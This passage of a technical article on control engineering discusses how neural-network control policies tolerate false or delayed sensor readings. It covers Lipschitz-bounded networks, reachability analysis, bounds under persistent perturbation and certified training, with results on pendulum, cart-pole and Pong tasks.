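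On an unstable plant, the same filter can make the loop impossible to stabilize. No proportional gain can stabilize the example plant that grows by 2% a second once the filter's time constant exceeds about 50 seconds, which is also the longest dead time the plant can tolerate.

The rate limit does little harm to the self-regulating plant. After a setpoint step of 10 units, the plant takes 42 seconds instead of 22 to cover the first two-thirds of the way. The limit harms the unstable plant much more. Without it, the actuator can recover the plant from up to 10 units from its setpoint. If the actuator needs a minute to go from rest to full power, that distance shrinks to about 6 units. And if false readings have driven this slower actuator to full power in the wrong direction, it cannot reverse in time to save the plant, even if true readings resume while the plant is exactly at its setpoint.

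A simpler remedy for isolated wrong samples is to give the policy the median of the last three readings. This blocks any single wrong value but not two in a row, and it delays the signal by about one sample.

Each of these additions changes the loop in which the policy learned, so an assessor should repeat the paired-run tests after one is installed.

### Networks with a guaranteed bound on their gain

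Another approach caps the policy gain in every state by capping the network's Lipschitz constant. A network alternates between linear layers, which multiply their inputs by a matrix of weights, and activation functions, most of which never stretch a difference between two inputs. The network's Lipschitz constant therefore cannot exceed the product of the matrices' largest stretch factors. Spectral normalization, the best-known method, divides each matrix by its largest stretch factor, so that no layer can enlarge a difference. Multiplying the network's output by a constant γ then keeps the Lipschitz constant at or below γ, whatever weights training finds.

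This guarantee can restrict the network far more than necessary. Suppose one layer doubles its first input and halves its second, and the next layer does the opposite. Together they leave every difference unchanged, but the product of their largest stretch factors is 4. After normalization, the pair shrinks every difference to a quarter of its size, so the network responds much more weakly than its bound allows.

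*On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks* (Barbara, Wang and Manchester, 2024) compares four ways of building such networks. They are spectral normalization, a related method called AOL, a method called Cayley that uses only length-preserving matrices, and the Sandwich layer. A Sandwich layer places an activation function between two matrices and bounds the three together, so one matrix may stretch a difference if the other compensates.

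Their first task was to swing a pendulum upright and hold it there with limited torque. The best policy switches abruptly between full torque in one direction and full torque in the other, so a small reading error can reverse the action. An ordinary network averaged a reward of −153, and a Sandwich network with a bound of 4 did almost as well, at −157. The researchers then delayed the readings by 0.1 seconds in one test and, in another, added small errors optimized against the policy through the simulated physics. The ordinary network failed to keep the pendulum upright in either test, while the Sandwich network succeeded in both, with minor swings under the optimized errors. Its tolerance of delay fits the earlier finding that dead time lowers the highest stable gain.

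Lowering the bound to 3 made the policies control the pendulum worse, even with correct readings. A controller needs a minimum gain to stabilize an unstable plant, and training cannot reach that gain if the bound rules it out.

The second task was the video game Pong, where the highest score is 21. The table gives averages over four training runs with 20 games each. Attack size is the square root of the summed squares of all pixel changes. The last column gives the smallest attack size at which the policy lost on average.

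| Network | Guaranteed bound | Score with true images | Smallest winning attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 20.1 | 19.5 |
| Spectral normalization | 10 | −19.4 | Not tested |
| Spectral normalization | 100 | 14.8 | 21.3 |
| Cayley | 10 | 17.8 | 154 |
| Sandwich | 5 | 17.5 | 183 |
| Sandwich | 10 | 19.5 | More than 200 |
| Sandwich | 100 | 20.2 | 43.3 |

The ordinary network's Lipschitz constant was at least 738. When the researchers bounded the constant at 10, the loss in performance depended heavily on how they enforced the bound. Sandwich layers let the policy withstand attacks at least ten times as large and lowered its score by 0.6 points, while spectral normalization produced a policy that lost almost every point.

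Al Makdah and colleagues found a tradeoff that was harder to avoid. They limited the Lipschitz constant of networks that imitate an expert and tested them on a standard linear control problem and a simulated wheeled robot. Making the networks more tolerant of reading errors worsened their performance with correct readings. If the expert responds strongly to its readings, a network with a low gain cannot copy it closely, whatever layers it uses.

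For policies that choose from a list of actions, a bound can guarantee that the choice does not change. Nie, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations*, built a network that gives each action a score. No score can change by more than the largest error in any single input. Each unit sorts its inputs by size and adds them up with fixed weights that sum to less than 1, so training adjusts only the offsets. If the best action leads the second-best by 0.06, the policy will still choose it when every input is wrong by up to 0.03. The network learns by imitating an ordinary policy, with an extra training term that widens the lead.

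This guarantee cannot hold everywhere in a plant whose state changes continuously. A heater policy that uses both on and off must switch at some temperature, and the lead there is zero. An assessor should ask how large the lead is near the safe limits, because an average over all states hides the switching points.

### A limit set by the plant and its sensors

Better layers can reduce the performance lost to robustness but cannot eliminate it, because part of the loss comes from the plant. Lee and colleagues proved a lower bound on this loss as well as the upper bound described earlier. Their robust controller must perform worse than the ordinary one under purely random disturbances, and the minimum loss is larger when disturbances can easily move the plant under its ordinary controller. In the corresponding problem of estimating a state from one noisy measurement, the loss grows as the measurement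 responds more weakly to the state.

The paper illustrates this with a pole balanced on a cart. A camera watches a single point on the pole and measures only its horizontal position, from which the controller has to infer both the cart's position and the pole's lean. As the watched point moves down from the tip, the lean becomes harder to infer and the trade-off between ordinary and worst-case performance gets steeper, even though the plant and actuator stay the same.

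The mechanics of the pole explain why. When the cart moves right, the pole starts to fall left. The tip hardly moves at first, but a lower point first moves right with the cart and then left with the falling pole. The measurement therefore starts off in the wrong direction. In an unstable plant, such wrong-way movement raises the minimum peak of T, the loop's multiplier for sensor errors. A standard result gives that minimum:

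peak of T ≥ (z + p) / (z − p)

Here p is the rate at which the pole falls, about 3.2 per second for the paper's cart and pole, and z is a rate that gets smaller as the wrong-way movement gets stronger.

| Height of the watched point (share of pole length) | z, per second | Lowest possible peak of T |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 14.0 | 1.6 |
| 90% | 9.9 | 2.0 |
| 85% | 8.1 | 2.3 |

No controller that relies on this one measurement can do better, however it was trained, but raising the camera's aim by a tenth of the pole's length improves the result.

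Lee and colleagues also simulated the full nonlinear pole at these three heights. The controller designed for worst-case errors outperformed the ordinary one at every height, and its advantage grew as the watched point moved down. Poor sensing thus increases both the performance lost to robustness and the need for robustness. Their controllers are linear, and in their trade-off curves the worst-case input acts on the force instead of the reading, so the curves do not directly measure tolerance of false readings.

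### Carrying a box of states through the loop

Tests can only sample the errors that might occur. Reachability analysis instead calculates a region that is certain to contain every state the plant could reach. Everett, Habibi and colleagues (2021), in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, do this for a linear plant with a neural network as its controller:

1. Start with a box that contains every possible starting state, such as 49 to 51 °C.
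2. Widen it by the largest reading error to get a box of possible readings.
3. For that box, calculate two linear functions of the reading, one that the network's output never exceeds and one that it never falls below.
4. Put these functions into the plant's equation, add the largest disturbance, and find the highest and lowest next value of each state variable.
5. Use those values as the next box and repeat.

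If no box touches the forbidden states, the plant is safe for as many steps as the calculation covers. The limits on the reading error can differ from step to step, so an assessor can allow a large error for ten seconds and none afterwards, then check that the boxes shrink again.

The linear functions in step 3 matter because they keep the link between reading and action. Suppose the self-regulating example plant starts within 1 unit of its setpoint, and its readings can be wrong by up to 0.5 units. A cruder method finds the strongest and weakest possible actions and allows either in every state. Like the Lipschitz bound for walking robots, this does not account for the direction of the policy's correction, and the box reaches 9 units either way after a minute. Keeping the link shrinks the box to 0.43 units either way.

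With a real network, the boxes still grow for several reasons. The two linear functions leave a gap around the network's curve, which widens as the box grows. When the plant has several states, the true region is usually slanted or curved, so a box around it includes corners that the plant cannot reach, and the next step treats those corners as reachable. Actuator limits add a little more growth because Everett and colleagues represent them as extra network layers, which also need enclosing.

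The usual remedy is to split the starting box into smaller ones, follow each separately and combine the results. Ten slices per variable make 100 boxes for two variables and 10,000 for four, so the computation grows steeply with the number of states. Everett and colleagues therefore run ordinary simulations as well, and split only the boxes whose bounds lie farthest outside the simulated range. Their bounds had a fifth of the excess of an earlier method's and took less than a hundredth of the computing time. They also applied the method to a quadrotor and to a system with 270 states.

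The loop may be safe even if a box touches a forbidden state, because a loose calculation can make the box include states that the loop never reaches. More splitting may remove the overlap.

### A bound for errors that never end

Reachability analysis covers only a fixed number of steps, but a sensor may be slightly wrong for years. Wang, Weng and Daniel (2019), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Policy Under Persistent Adversarial Perturbation*, prove a bound that holds forever for any error that stays below a given size.

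To prove that the readings stay within some range, the program first assumes that they do. It calculates the largest action the network can take in that range, then the largest readings that such actions and errors could cause. If these readings lie within the assumed range, the plant can never leave it. If not, the program widens the range and tries again.

The second calculation takes the plant's response to a single brief push and adds up its absolute values over all later steps. This sum covers the worst possible timing of pushes. For the self-regulating example loop, it gives 8 units for errors of up to 10, the same as for a constant offset. For the trolley on its track, it gives 32 units, compared with 25 for the worst smooth wave.

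An unstable plant's response never fades, so the sum would be infinite. The method therefore splits the network into a linear part, which stabilizes the plant, and a remainder. It then treats the remainder as the policy controlling the stabilized plant.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on a pole balanced on a cart, with errors in the angle reading. They note that many networks with a perfect training score lost control when the simulation ran longer than in training. For a network trained to be steadier, they proved that the pole would stay within 0.7 degrees of upright if the reading was off by at most 0.074 degrees. A classical method based on the network's Lipschitz constant could handle errors of only up to 0.014 degrees.

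The same experiment shows that random testing can greatly underestimate the worst case. In a million steps with random errors of up to 0.07 degrees, the pole deviated by at most 0.073 degrees. A sequence of errors of the same size, calculated from the loop's response, excited the loop's resonance and moved the pole by 0.44 degrees. The true worst case lies between 0.44 degrees and the proven bound of 0.7 degrees. The bound is therefore at most 1.6 times the true worst case, which the random test underestimated by a factor of at least six.

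The method does not need a smooth network. It also worked when the action could take only certain fixed values, so that no Lipschitz constant exists. But it proves only that deviations stay bounded, not that the plant returns to its setpoint once the readings are true again.

### Training the controller together with its proof

A finished network may be safe but hard to prove safe. Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026), in *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, therefore train the controller and its certificate at the same time. The certificate is a second network that computes a storage function, V, which measures the distance from equilibrium much as a Lyapunov function does. Within a region where V stays below some value, it has to satisfy two conditions for every allowed disturbance:

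- The next state is still in the region.
- V(next state) − V(state) ≤ γ² · (disturbance)² − (deviation)²

Summing the second condition over a whole run shows that the total squared deviation is at most γ² times the total squared disturbance, plus the starting value of V. γ is therefore an upper bound on the loop's gain.

During training, a search program looks for states and disturbances that break either condition, and the training adjusts both networks to remove these counterexamples. The training also rewards a larger region. Afterwards, a verification program divides the region into pieces and proves that both conditions hold on each piece.

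The only plant was a simulated inverted pendulum weighing 0.15 kg and half a metre long, whose motor can barely hold it horizontal. In one experiment, a disturbance changed the torque by up to a tenth of the motor's maximum. In the other, the torque reaching the pendulum could differ from the command by up to 25%. The table gives the area of the certified region, a range of angles multiplied by a range of angular speeds.

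| Method | Area with torque disturbance | Area with 25% torque uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Classical proof, original controller | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| New verification, original controller | 8.2 | 6.0 |
| Certificate trained, controller unchanged | 10.8 | 7.1 |
| Certificate and controller trained together | 12.5 | 8.1 |

The final region in the first experiment is 78 times as large as the classical one, but most of this gain comes from better verification. The original controller was already safe over a region 51 times as large as the classical one, but the classical method could not prove it. Training the controller as well as the certificate added only about 15% in each experiment. The new proofs took between 9 minutes and nearly two hours, compared with about two seconds for the classical one.

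The gain bound was loose. With γ = 100, it allows a typical deviation of 7.5 (in radians and radians per second combined) when a disturbance stays at its limit, so the useful part of the guarantee is probably that the pendulum never leaves the region. Neither experiment included false readings. The disturbance in the conditions could be a reading error, but the certified region might then be much smaller.

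### What the proofs take for granted

All these proofs rely on a model of the plant, so if the model omits a lag or gets it wrong, they can be wrong about the real plant, just as a simulation can. Everett and colleagues assume that the plant's equations are known exactly, except for bounded disturbances. Wang and colleagues allow for model error. In one test, they estimated the cart and pole's equations from 100 short simulated runs and used the spread between repeated estimates as the error limit. The certified reading errors came close to those for the true linear model, but a limit estimated this way is only probably large enough. Junnarkar and colleagues allow for 25% uncertainty in the torque at each instant, which does not cover a motor that responds late.

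The proofs also need a maximum size for the reading error, which is the harder assumption to justify for a false reading. Calibration data can support a limit of 0.074 degrees for a working angle sensor, but a sensor that sticks or jumps to the end of its scale exceeds that limit, and the proof no longer applies. The assessor can use the sensor's full range as the limit, which is always valid but often too large for any proof to succeed. A monitor that rejects implausible readings can justify a smaller limit. The policy then has to run without the rejected readings, so the proof must also cover an outage as long as the monitor might reject them.
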